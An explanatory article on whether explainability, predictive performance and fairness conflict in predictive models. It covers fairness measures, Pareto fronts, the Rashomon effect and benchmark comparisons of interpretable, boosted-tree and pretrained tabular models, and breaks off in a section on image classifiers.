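# Trade-offs between explainability, predictive performance and fairness in AI systems

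## What do explainability, performance and fairness mean, and what is a trade-off between them?

A predictive system uses what an organisation knows about a person or case to estimate something it does not yet know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, or which tax returns deserve a second look. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies run such systems, and they usually want performance, explainability and fairness from them. Performance means that the predictions turn out right. Explainability is how far people can get true and usable reasons for what the system does, by any method. In the technical literature, fairness mostly means that the system treats groups, such as women and men, equally in some stated respect.

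Whether explainability, predictive performance and fairness conflict depends heavily on how one measures them, and there is more than one way to measure each. Many people assume that they do conflict, for example that a bank must accept more bad loans if it uses a model its staff can understand.

### Training, testing and scoring a model

Most predictive systems learn from past cases. A lender, for instance, has a file of old loans in which each row describes one borrower (income, debts, missed payments) and records whether the borrower repaid. Data in rows and columns like these are called tabular data. A learning algorithm uses the data to choose a model, which is a function that turns a new applicant's details into a prediction. It searches a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, for the one whose predictions come closest to the recorded outcomes. Developers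 define "closest" by choosing a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong prediction, and the algorithm tries to minimize the average loss.

A close fit to past cases is weak evidence that a model will predict new ones well, because a flexible enough model can memorise the past cases, including their accidental features. This is called overfitting, and developers guard against it by holding back some data for testing. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a project to detect chlorine in chemical compounds that used 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing. In a project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, the model was trained on five years of weather records and tested on the next two. It failed the test because it raised too many false alarms. With smaller datasets, developers can leave out a tenth of the cases, train on the rest, test on the omitted tenth and repeat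 the process many times.

The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Error is the share it gets wrong. Both can mislead when an outcome is rare. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a model that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. The model is almost always right but useless for assessing risk. It therefore helps to count the two kinds of mistake separately, which for a lender are rejecting people who would have repaid and approving people who default.

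Many models first produce a risk score, such as a 30% chance of default, and leave the lender to set the threshold above which it refuses. If both mistakes cost the same, a threshold of one half gives the lowest expected cost. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk is above one fifth. Two common measures judge the score itself, before anyone has picked a threshold:

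- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration asks whether the scores are right as probabilities. Among applicants with a score of 30%, about 30% should default.

AUC measures only how well a model's scores rank the people in the test sample. Halving every score would leave AUC unchanged but make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated. AUC also varies with who is in the sample. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) relays an example from fertility medicine in which a reported AUC was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases.

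### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two quite different routes to explainability. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Examples are a decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions, a scorecard that a doctor can memorise, and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one separately plotted curve for each input. Rudin and colleagues stress that the standard varies with the subject. For tabular data, using few inputs usually helps. Nobody would find an image classifier easier to understand because it looked at only a few pixels. They write the training of such a model as the search for the lowest value of

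average loss + C × interpretability penalty,

sometimes with a hard limit on top, such as a maximum number of rules. The constant C sets how much extra loss the developer will accept for a more readable model.

The other route starts from a black box, a model whose workings a person cannot follow even with full access to it. After the model is trained, a separate method produces an account of its output, called a post-hoc explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also uses the term "black box" for proprietary formulas, though publishing a formula would end its secrecy without making it less complex. Three types of post-hoc explanation recur in the literature.

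Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% predicted risk of default and one applicant has 22%. The attribution might divide the 12-point difference into nine points for missed payments, five for a short employment record, and minus two for a good income.

A surrogate is a simple model that developers train to predict a black box's outputs rather than the real outcomes. They can then read the surrogate and count how often it agrees with the black box. As Rudin points out, a surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about the black box one time in ten.

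A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs, usually a small one, that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant might be told that their application would have succeeded with 4,000 less debt. This gives the applicant something to act on but doesn't explain the rest of the model.

An explanation can be faithful, plausible or useful, and these qualities do not always increase together. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader. An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could imitate it fairly accurately with a rule about race, which the original never uses. Usefulness has to be tested with people. Gunning and Aha,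 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe how the US defence research agency planned to test whether users are satisfied with an explanation, can predict what the system will do, perform their own task better, and trust the system when they should. Counting a model's rules is much easier, which is why so many comparisons use model size as a stand-in for explainability.

### Three measures of fairness

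Deleting the column that records sex or ethnicity often fails to make a lender's model fair, because the remaining columns carry the same information. *Classification* shows that many features, each only slightly related to group membership, can together identify the group with high accuracy, so a model trained without the column can end up computing much the same function as one trained with it. Fairness measures therefore compare results across groups. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) sorts most existing group measures into three families, each with several names.

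- Equal selection rates (independence, or demographic parity): the same share of each group gets a loan.
- Equal error rates (separation, or equalised odds): among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan, and likewise among people who would default. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, looks only at those who would repay.
- Equal meaning of a score (sufficiency): people with the same score or decision have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. A strict form for risk scores, which *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls calibration by group, requires that 30% of those with a score of 30% default in every group.

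An invented example shows how one set of decisions fares on all three.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 54 |
| Approved and would default | 4 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 76% | 62% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 87% |

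Error rates are equal, but selection rates differ by 14 points, and approval is a better sign of repayment in group 1 than in group 2. These differences arise because the base rate, the share of each group that has the outcome in question, is 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Even a perfect model, approving exactly those who would repay, would select 80% of one group and 60% of the other, so it would satisfy the second and third measures but fail the first. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) explains that separation and sufficiency allow disparities that differences in the true outcomes can explain, while independence does not. Someone who thinks the recorded outcomes reflect past injustice has a reason to prefer equal selection rates. Because the measures can conflict when base rates differ, a claim that a model is fair needs to specify which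 measure it uses.

### When one model costs something that another does not

Now suppose the lender has four candidate models, also invented. The gap is the difference in approval rates between two groups, in percentage points. The number of rules is a proxy for how hard a model is to follow.

| Model | Error | Gap between groups | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 12 points | thousands |
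| B | 19% | 6 points | 12 |
| C | 21% | 5 points | 8 |
| D | 22% | 8 points | 15 |

B makes fewer errors than D, has a smaller gap and needs fewer rules, so nobody has a reason to choose D on these counts. B Pareto-dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. C also dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another. A has the lowest error, C has the smallest gap and the fewest rules, and B is slightly worse than the best model on each count. These three models form the Pareto front, and a gain on one count requires a loss on another only when moving along the front. For example, moving from B to C raises error by two points, but narrows the gap by one point and removes four rules.

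A lender that had tried only A and D would see the gap fall by four points while error rose by four, and might well mistakenly conclude that each one-point reduction in the gap requires an extra point of error. Moving from A to B reduces the gap by six points and raises error by only one, so most of the extra error under D comes from D being a poor model rather than from the reduction in the gap.

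Choosing among A, B and C takes a judgement about what matters, and there are two standard ways to put that judgement into numbers. The first is a weighted sum. Ignoring the number of rules for now, the lender adds to each model's error its gap multiplied by a weight *w*. With a weight of 0.5, A comes to 24, B to 22, C to 23.5 and D to 26, so B wins. A wins if the weight is below one sixth, C wins if it is above 2, and D never wins. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) similarly varies a fairness weight from 0 to 1, so that those concerned can see how much performance they would lose at each level of fairness. The units need care, because if the lender also adds 0.01 points per rule, A's thousands of rules add at least 20 points to its total and rule it out, while B's twelve add only 0.12.

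The second way is to set minimum requirements on some measures and choose the model that does best on the remaining one. If the gap may not exceed 8 points, B, C and D qualify, and B has the lowest error. If it may not exceed 5, only C qualifies. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) lists both approaches among the established ways to search a front. They do not always reach the same models. For example, a fifth model, E, might have 20.5% error, a gap of 5.6 points and ten rules. None of the others would dominate it, and a lender that requires a gap below 5.7 points would choose it for its error rate. But whatever weight the gap is given, either B or C has a better weighted sum than E.

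The choice of weights also matters on real data. *MESD* (2026), a paper on whether explanations are equally good for different subgroups, generated a front of models on several datasets, including one of German credit records, and then varied the weights on performance, fairness and the quality of explanations across groups. On the credit data, weights that favoured performance selected a model with a gap in selection rates of about 0.11, while weights that favoured fairness selected one with a gap of about 0.02 and almost the same AUC. The difference in explanation quality between subgroups grew from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0007 on the paper's own scale. The paper treats this as a three-way trade-off, though the selection gap changed far more than the difference in explanation quality.

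A model on the front is not necessarily a good one. A model that approves every applicant has one rule and no gap in approval rates, so nothing in the table dominates it, no matter how many loans go bad. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the same problem with error and model size, where a tiny model with a large error tends to stay on the front although no user would accept it. The front also changes with the definition of fairness. If the lender had measured the gap in error rates instead of approval rates, the order of the four models might have been different. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work on yes-or-no classifiers which found that the achievable front depends critically on the fairness measure.

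### Every possible model, or the models someone has tried

The table holds only the models that the lender built, and a sixth model might dominate them all. The claim that a smaller gap requires lower accuracy can therefore mean either that no possible model could do better or only that nobody has yet found one that does. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly. It studies which decisions are optimal among "all conceivable classification algorithms", whereas most machine learning research studies the front that one can derive from the data at hand.

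A claim about every possible model requires a proof, which depends on assumptions. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) defines fairness as equal error rates across groups. Performance is the amount of information that the prediction carries about the true outcome. Unfairness is the amount it carries about group membership once the true outcome is known, which is zero exactly when error rates are equal. Xu finds that a trade-off is not inevitable in general, because perfect prediction and perfect fairness can coexist in special cases. The trade-off becomes strict under further conditions. The main one is that the other features reveal nothing about group membership among people with the same outcome. A model with equal error rates can then perform no better than the best model that ignores group membership, and any better performance comes with some unfairness. Xu acknowledges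 that raw data may not meet the main condition.

Xu also proves that a random choice between two fixed models can reach any point on the best front, or come arbitrarily close to it. In the loan example, a lender could send 60% of applications to B and 40% to C. If both models favour the same group, the average error is 19.8%, lower than E's, and the gap is 5.6 points, the same as E's. However, two identical applicants may get different answers, and staff have to know twenty rules.

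A plainer piece of reasoning applies to interpretability. Demanding an interpretable model means searching a smaller family of models, one that lies inside the larger family. The best member of the smaller family can never fit the training data better than the best member of the larger one, since the larger family contains it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start from this observation and show why it does not settle what happens on new data. They split a model's error on new cases into two parts:

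- approximation error, the error of the best model in the family, which a restriction can only raise or leave alone;
- estimation error, the extra error that arises because the algorithm has only a limited sample and picks a model other than the best.

A smaller family of models has less room to mistake accidents for patterns, so estimation error may fall. If the unrestricted family has 15 points of approximation error and 6 of estimation error, its total is 21. If the interpretable family has 17 and 2, its total is 19, so the interpretable model fits the old loans less well but makes fewer mistakes on new ones. With enough data, estimation error is small for both families and this advantage disappears. In the standard bound, the possible difference between training error and test error grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four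 times the data halves it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur, since requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. The argument relies only on one family lying inside the other, so it applies equally to a limit on the gap between groups.

The argument assumes that people can sort models into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training data, and that the algorithm finds the best fit. The second assumption often fails. For example, a rule of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold, or all of these, or all of these" is easy to read, but no efficient method can reliably learn it in that form unless a conjecture accepted by most theorists is false. An efficient method can learn the same rule in a much longer, less readable form. An interpretable model may therefore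 look inaccurate only because the algorithm failed to find a good one.

### Where the falling curve came from

The familiar view that accuracy falls as interpretability rises owes much to two sources. One is Breiman, who graded methods on both qualities. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. After he explained a tree about court delays to a group of Colorado judges, one of them said he had always known that the people in a certain district were dragging their feet. Random forests, which combine the predictions of 50 or 100 trees by vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Results on ten datasets supported the prediction grades. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten, with error rates of 3.4% against 12.4% in recognising letters, but only 24.2% against 25.3% in predicting diabetes. Breiman concluded that "accuracy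 generally requires more complex prediction methods", which he called the Occam dilemma.

Breiman's evidence is limited to the models he tried. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that his simple models were linear models and trees from CART, a 1984 procedure that builds a tree step by step without searching for the best tree overall. Modern computers can find small trees that predict better. Breiman himself observed in his essay that many different models often predict about equally well, which is another reason for doubt.

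The second source is a slide from Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation that DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave to prospective bidders for its explainable AI programme in August 2016. The slide plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate method and decision trees as the most explainable. The chart was labelled "notional" and showed what DARPA wanted to change through new methods that would be easier to explain and still perform well. Three years later, Gunning and Aha still called the graph notional, but they also wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

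Rudin criticised the chart as fictional because no data had produced it and neither axis had a scale. She also found it unclear which algorithms a fair test would compare, since comparing a tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would prove little. Turek showed the chart again in later DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still marked as notional. A few pages later, Turek presented results from the programme in which a technique originally developed for explanation raised an image classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

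## Does an interpretable model predict less well?

For tabular data, a good interpretable model often predicts about as well as a conventional black box, such as a large collection of decision trees. When it does worse, the difference is usually small. Newer black boxes pretrained on artificial tables outperform interpretable models by a wider margin, and much of that gap emerged in 2026. For images and language, researchers have more often found that interpretable models predict less well.

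### The case against assuming a cost

In theory, using only interpretable models can raise error on new cases, lower it or leave it unchanged. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, therefore argue that developers should stop assuming it raises error. When an algorithm returns a complicated model that predicts well, the developer cannot tell whether the complexity was necessary, because the algorithm never looked for a simple model.

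Their main example is a set of credit records from FICO, a large US credit-scoring company. FICO released the data for a 2018 competition in which entrants had to produce post-hoc explanations of black-box models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model of these data could be both accurate and interpretable. The 23 inputs describe a person's credit history, and the outcome is whether the person defaulted. The table gives average results over ten test samples.

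| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The two-layer additive model is interpretable. It groups related inputs, such as those about missed payments, fits a small model to each group, and combines the results in one more small model. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to another, so most of the differences in the table are too small to matter. Even simpler models were nearly as accurate. A single decision tree with seven leaves and a GAM that used 11 of the inputs each reached about 72% and took less than ten seconds to compute.

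Rudin helped develop the additive model, and she and her colleagues chose the dataset, so the example shows what is possible, not what is typical. They report very similar results on many other datasets and offer a theory of why this should happen so often.

### Why an accurate simple model is likely to exist

Breiman gave the existence of many different but about equally good models a name, the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this effect into something measurable. Let *F* be a family of models, L̂(*f*) the average loss of model *f* on the training data, and *f̂* the model in the family with the lowest such loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

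R(F, θ) = { *f* in F : L̂(*f*) ≤ L̂(*f̂*) + θ }.

If the family is finite, the Rashomon ratio is the share of its models that belong to the set:

Rashomon ratio = |R(F, θ)| / |F|.

Suppose the best tree of a certain size gets 27% of past loans wrong and θ is 0.01. The Rashomon set then contains every tree of that size that gets at most 28% wrong. If 5,000 out of a million possible trees qualify, the ratio is 0.5%. For families with infinitely many models, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

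*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why these sets tend to be large for data about people. The explanation begins with noise, which is randomness in the outcome that the recorded inputs cannot account for. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows on the day of release.

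Noise makes a model's performance vary more from case to case. Suppose a model has an error rate of L, and each recorded outcome is then flipped at random with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. The error rate becomes L + ρ(1 − 2L). The variance of the model's loss is its error rate times one minus its error rate, which is highest when the error rate is one half. If L is 10% and ρ is 20%, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

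Higher variance makes results on the training data a poorer guide to results on new data. Let *n* be the number of training cases, N the number of models whose true loss is close to the best, and σ² the largest variance among those models. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each of these models satisfies

true loss − training loss ≤ (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/δ)).

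In the example above, the rise in variance alone makes the second term 46% larger. A model's performance on the training data can therefore overstate its performance on new data by more, and a flexible algorithm has more opportunity to overfit.

A careful developer will notice the overfitting when testing on held-out data and will switch to a simpler family. In simulations of this process on four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower and shallower trees as noise increased. For boosted trees, which add up many small trees, it selected fewer trees.

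Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family. Allowing trees one more level of questions greatly increases the number of possible trees, and most of the new ones are bad. The authors prove that the share of good trees, called the Rashomon ratio, falls as trees get deeper, provided that every leaf of every good tree classifies a clear majority of its cases correctly and that the data include enough uninformative inputs. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets and found that it fell as trees grew from one to seven levels and linear models from one to four inputs.

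The last step is to show that a large set of good models contains a simple one. We can represent each model as a point, with models that behave similarly close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If we pack as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls. A larger set fits more balls.

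This argument relies on two claims more than their proofs justify. One is the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable, partly because any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to a single tree. But that tree is deeper than the ones it replaces, so the equivalence does not guarantee that a readable tree is close.

The other is the Rashomon ratio itself, which compares models only with the best in their own family. If every model in a family were equally bad, the ratio would be 100%. The link between simplicity and accuracy comes from the developer's test on held-out data, in which the simpler family did at least as well. If a forest of 300 trees does better in that test, the argument no longer applies.

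The authors acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mainly on experiments. In one, they randomly flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted all the good trees of limited depth. The count rose on average as they added noise. They have a full proof for one case, ridge regression (a linear method that penalises large coefficients) with noise in the inputs. Most of their other results concern losses that simply count errors. Under a loss that punishes large mistakes heavily, a single unusual case could determine which models qualify as good.

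The theory does suggest an easy check. If several very different standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and looking for an interpretable model is worth the effort. Semenova and colleagues (2019) also found the same pattern in all 52 datasets they examined. As they moved to more complex model families, training error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio began to fall. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

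Finding the simple model can be hard even when one exists, which is partly why step-by-step procedures such as CART remained standard for so long. Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring how well black boxes perform, then trying to match that performance with interpretable methods from the 2020s. Some newer algorithms list every good model of a given type, usually within minutes. The developer can then choose one that fits expert knowledge or, as the next section discusses, one that treats groups more equally.

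### Where the argument fails

The argument gives no reason to expect a good simple model when outcomes contain little noise and follow a complicated pattern. Rudin and colleagues say that such cases are easy to construct and that the Rashomon set can then be extremely small.

Their observation also helps explain why surrogates are often disappointing. The black-box outputs they imitate contain no noise. If the black box is complicated, a simple imitation will usually disagree with it in some cases. A simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes may still predict them as well as the black box does.

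Some patterns can be captured by one kind of interpretable model but not another. Suppose there are eight independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of them are "yes". No single input helps predict the outcome, so a GAM fitted in the usual way would learn eight flat curves and predict no better than chance. A decision tree would need 256 leaves to represent the rule, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by interactions among many inputs, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

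Raw images and text are another exception. A single pixel means little, and the most successful methods are neural networks designed around how pixels or words relate to their neighbours. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage here. They would also allow black boxes for tasks where nobody needs a reason for the output, such as tracing the outline of an organ in a scan, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

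Simple models can still do well on some problems with little noise. Images of handwritten digits are one example, because the digits differ so clearly from one another that almost any method can tell them apart.

The argument is therefore strongest for predicting uncertain human outcomes from tabular data. Rudin and colleagues expect simple models to do well at predicting outcomes such as rearrest, loan default, hospital readmission and death. Many of the decisions for which people most often demand explanations depend on predictions like these.

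### What comparisons on many datasets found

Researchers began testing this question on collections of datasets long before this theory existed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier by the statistician David Hand, who used datasets from a popular public repository. He found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. In those cases, choosing the simple model meant giving up less than a tenth of the complex model's predictive power, which may matter in some uses and not in others.

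More recent comparisons include GAMs that can learn curves of almost any shape. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Patrick Zschech and colleagues compared five kinds of GAM with six traditional machine learning models and found no strict trade-off. Several of the same researchers then carried out a larger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and examined the GAMs' plots to judge how readable they were. They again concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. This finding rules out a general law that more interpretability means less accuracy, but a GAM can still predict less accurately on a particular dataset.

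François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens compared simple and black-box classifiers on almost 100 datasets. They reported in 2023 that the two were about equally accurate on almost 70% of the datasets, while the simple model was less accurate on the other 30% or so.

Other researchers have found a negative relationship. One group scored types of model on interpretability by combining objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with people's subjective rankings. Higher scores were correlated with significantly lower predictive performance. This correlation covers the whole range of models, including weak ones. If linear models are the easiest to read and also predict badly, they will make the correlation more negative even if a GAM matches the best black box. A developer choosing a model needs to know how well the best acceptable interpretable model predicts, which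 the correlation doesn't show.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) helps to identify that model. The study tested interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Its total of 16 methods includes nine for numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with four counted in both groups. All the methods are interpretable in some sense, so the study cannot show whether black-box models would have done better.

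For each dataset, Billa and colleagues trained on half of the cases, used a quarter to adjust settings and tested on the remaining quarter, repeating the process four times. They limited some settings to keep the models readable. Ordinary decision trees, for example, could have at most six levels.

When the task was to predict a number, the choice of method mattered a great deal. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and the difference was not statistically significant. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage and most of the other methods performed about equally well.

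Anyone who compares a black box only with a linear model is therefore likely to overestimate how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, particularly when predicting numbers. The methods ranked in a fairly similar order when Billa and colleagues tested them on cases whose outcomes differed systematically from those in the training data. The EBM, symbolic regression and a GAM based on neural networks still ranked highest for predicting numbers.

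Two studies suggest that modern decision-tree algorithms mainly offer similar accuracy from a smaller tree. Billa and colleagues found that ordinary trees predicted slightly better than those from GOSDT, a modern algorithm that searches for the best small tree, but the GOSDT trees were considerably smaller. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree that belongs to the Rashomon set. This is compatible with Billa's result because the algorithm they used to list good trees penalises size as well as error, so CART's trees could be excluded for their size even if they predict well.

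GOSDT also took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary method. Billa and colleagues call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax". They also found a trade-off between readability and accuracy within linear models. Adding squares and products of the inputs made predictions more accurate but the formulas much longer. Dropping weak inputs shortened the formulas with no significant loss of accuracy.

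They also tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's general properties, such as its size and how far it departs from a straight-line relationship. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes and hardly at all for yes-or-no outcomes. So a lender predicting default cannot rely on a general rule to choose a model, and has to try several on its own data.

### Pretrained models for tables

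The studies above mostly compare models trained separately for each dataset. A tabular foundation model is instead one large neural network that its developers train in advance, usually on artificial tables. A lender, for example, supplies its past loans with their outcomes and the details of new applicants, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by a company that makes such models, describes how the artificial tables come about. A program draws a random network of causes and effects in which each quantity depends on others through a random function, plus noise. It takes some of the quantities as inputs and one as the outcome, and discards the table if the inputs cannot predict the outcome. After practising on a great many of these tables, the network learns to approximate

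p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the table of past cases, x the new applicant and y the unknown outcome. Each φ is one possible process that could have produced the data. In other words, the network averages the predictions of all the processes it has learned to expect, giving more weight to those that fit the past cases well.

These models are black boxes. The smallest in Neuralk-AI's family has 27 million parameters, and the larger of its two published models has 213 million. There is also no separate credit model to inspect, because each prediction comes from the general network together with the whole file of past loans.

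The main public comparison is TabArena, a benchmark that its organisers keep updating. It covers 51 datasets; the outcome is a category in 38 of them and a number in the other 13. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on another pretrained model, reproduces the full results for 99 entries as of October 2026. In the table below, "tuned" means that the settings were adjusted for each dataset, and "combined" means that the entry averages several versions of the model.

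| Entry | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | interpretable | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, default settings | black box | 1,000 | 28.0% |
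| Linear, tuned and combined | interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo, a rating system from chess, measures how often one entry beats another and ignores the margin of victory. The benchmark sets the default random forest at 1,000, and on the usual scale a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The last column measures the margin. It shows the percentage by which the best entry's error on each dataset is lower than the given entry's, averaged over the datasets. The two measures can rank entries differently. Kumo-Tabular wins slightly more often than LimiX-2, but LimiX-2 is closer to the best on average.

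The comparison between the EBM and XGBoost fits the earlier studies. XGBoost is 105 Elo points ahead, so it beats the EBM about two times in three, but their gaps to the best entry differ by only 2.8 points. The pretrained models are much further ahead on both measures.

On the 38 classification datasets, the average gaps are 22.1% for the EBM, 20.1% for XGBoost and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset where every gap equalled its average, XGBoost would have an AUC of about 0.805, Kumo-Tabular about 0.835 and the best linear entry about 0.77. Many lenders could ignore XGBoost's advantage over the EBM, but Kumo-Tabular's could affect a good number of decisions.

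The EBM falls further behind boosted trees when the outcome is a number. On the 13 datasets with numeric outcomes, the average gap is 16.4% for the EBM, 11.1% for XGBoost and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM therefore trails XGBoost by about five points, compared with two for classification, while its distance from Kumo-Tabular is about the same in both cases. The best linear entry has a gap of 38.7%, which fits the weak results that Billa and colleagues found for linear models on numeric outcomes.

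Much of the pretrained models' lead is very recent. The models at the top of the October table came out in 2026. TabPFN v2, a pretrained model published in 2025, has an Elo of 1,246 with its default settings, slightly below the tuned and combined EBM, perhaps partly because TabArena gives a model the random forest's score on any dataset it fails to process. The ranking is still changing. By 16 November it had 109 entries, and a newer version of LimiX-2 had passed Kumo-Tabular.

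These results weaken the general claim that black boxes have no advantage on tabular data. They are consistent with the Rashomon argument, which applies to data with noisy outcomes, but they make it harder to apply. If boosted trees, neural networks and an additive model all reach 73% accuracy, a developer may conclude that the remaining errors are noise. A pretrained model that reaches 77% on the same data would show that some of those errors came from a pattern the other methods had missed. Anyone who wants to know how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model should now include a pretrained model in the comparison.

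The averages are also a poor guide to any particular use. Cheng and colleagues warn that discarding unpredictable artificial tables may leave pretrained models less prepared for noisy data with weak signals, which they say describes many real datasets. There is some evidence of this in medicine. Across patient groups of 788 to 139,528 people, TabPFN beat the best conventional model on only about one task in six, and most differences in AUC were no larger than 0.02. The conventional models were not all interpretable, but such small differences leave little room for a large loss in predictive performance from using an interpretable model.

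Pretrained models can also miss patterns. Neuralk-AI tested several of them on the odd-or-even puzzle with eight inputs, after flipping 5% of the outcomes. Its own two published models and one competitor reached 95.4%, the highest accuracy possible, but Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4%.

It may be possible to make part of a pretrained model's reasoning visible. Cheng and colleagues cite research which found that differently designed models all end up making predictions in a simple way, by comparing a new case with similar past cases. A method called KernelICL, published in 2026, makes this final step explicit. It replaces the last part of the network with a weighted average of past outcomes:

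prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where each *y* is the outcome of a past case and each weight *w* reflects how similar that case is to the new one. A loan officer could see which past borrowers contributed most to an applicant's 30% risk of default. On 55 datasets, the change caused no measurable loss of performance.

The officer would still not know why the network rates those borrowers as similar, because nobody can follow how the large network computes similarity. KernelICL therefore lets people inspect the last step of a prediction but does not make the whole system interpretable. Billa and colleagues do count the nearest-neighbour method as interpretable. It also predicts from similar past cases, but it measures similarity with a simple formula.

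### Images and language

Basing an image classifier's predictions on concepts that people recognise can make it more interpretable. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published a design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model. To identify a bird, for example, one part of the model estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, and a second part predicts the species using only those estimates. A user can check the estimates and correct a wrong one, which may change the prediction. However, the first part is still a neural network, and nobody can follow how it produces the estimates.

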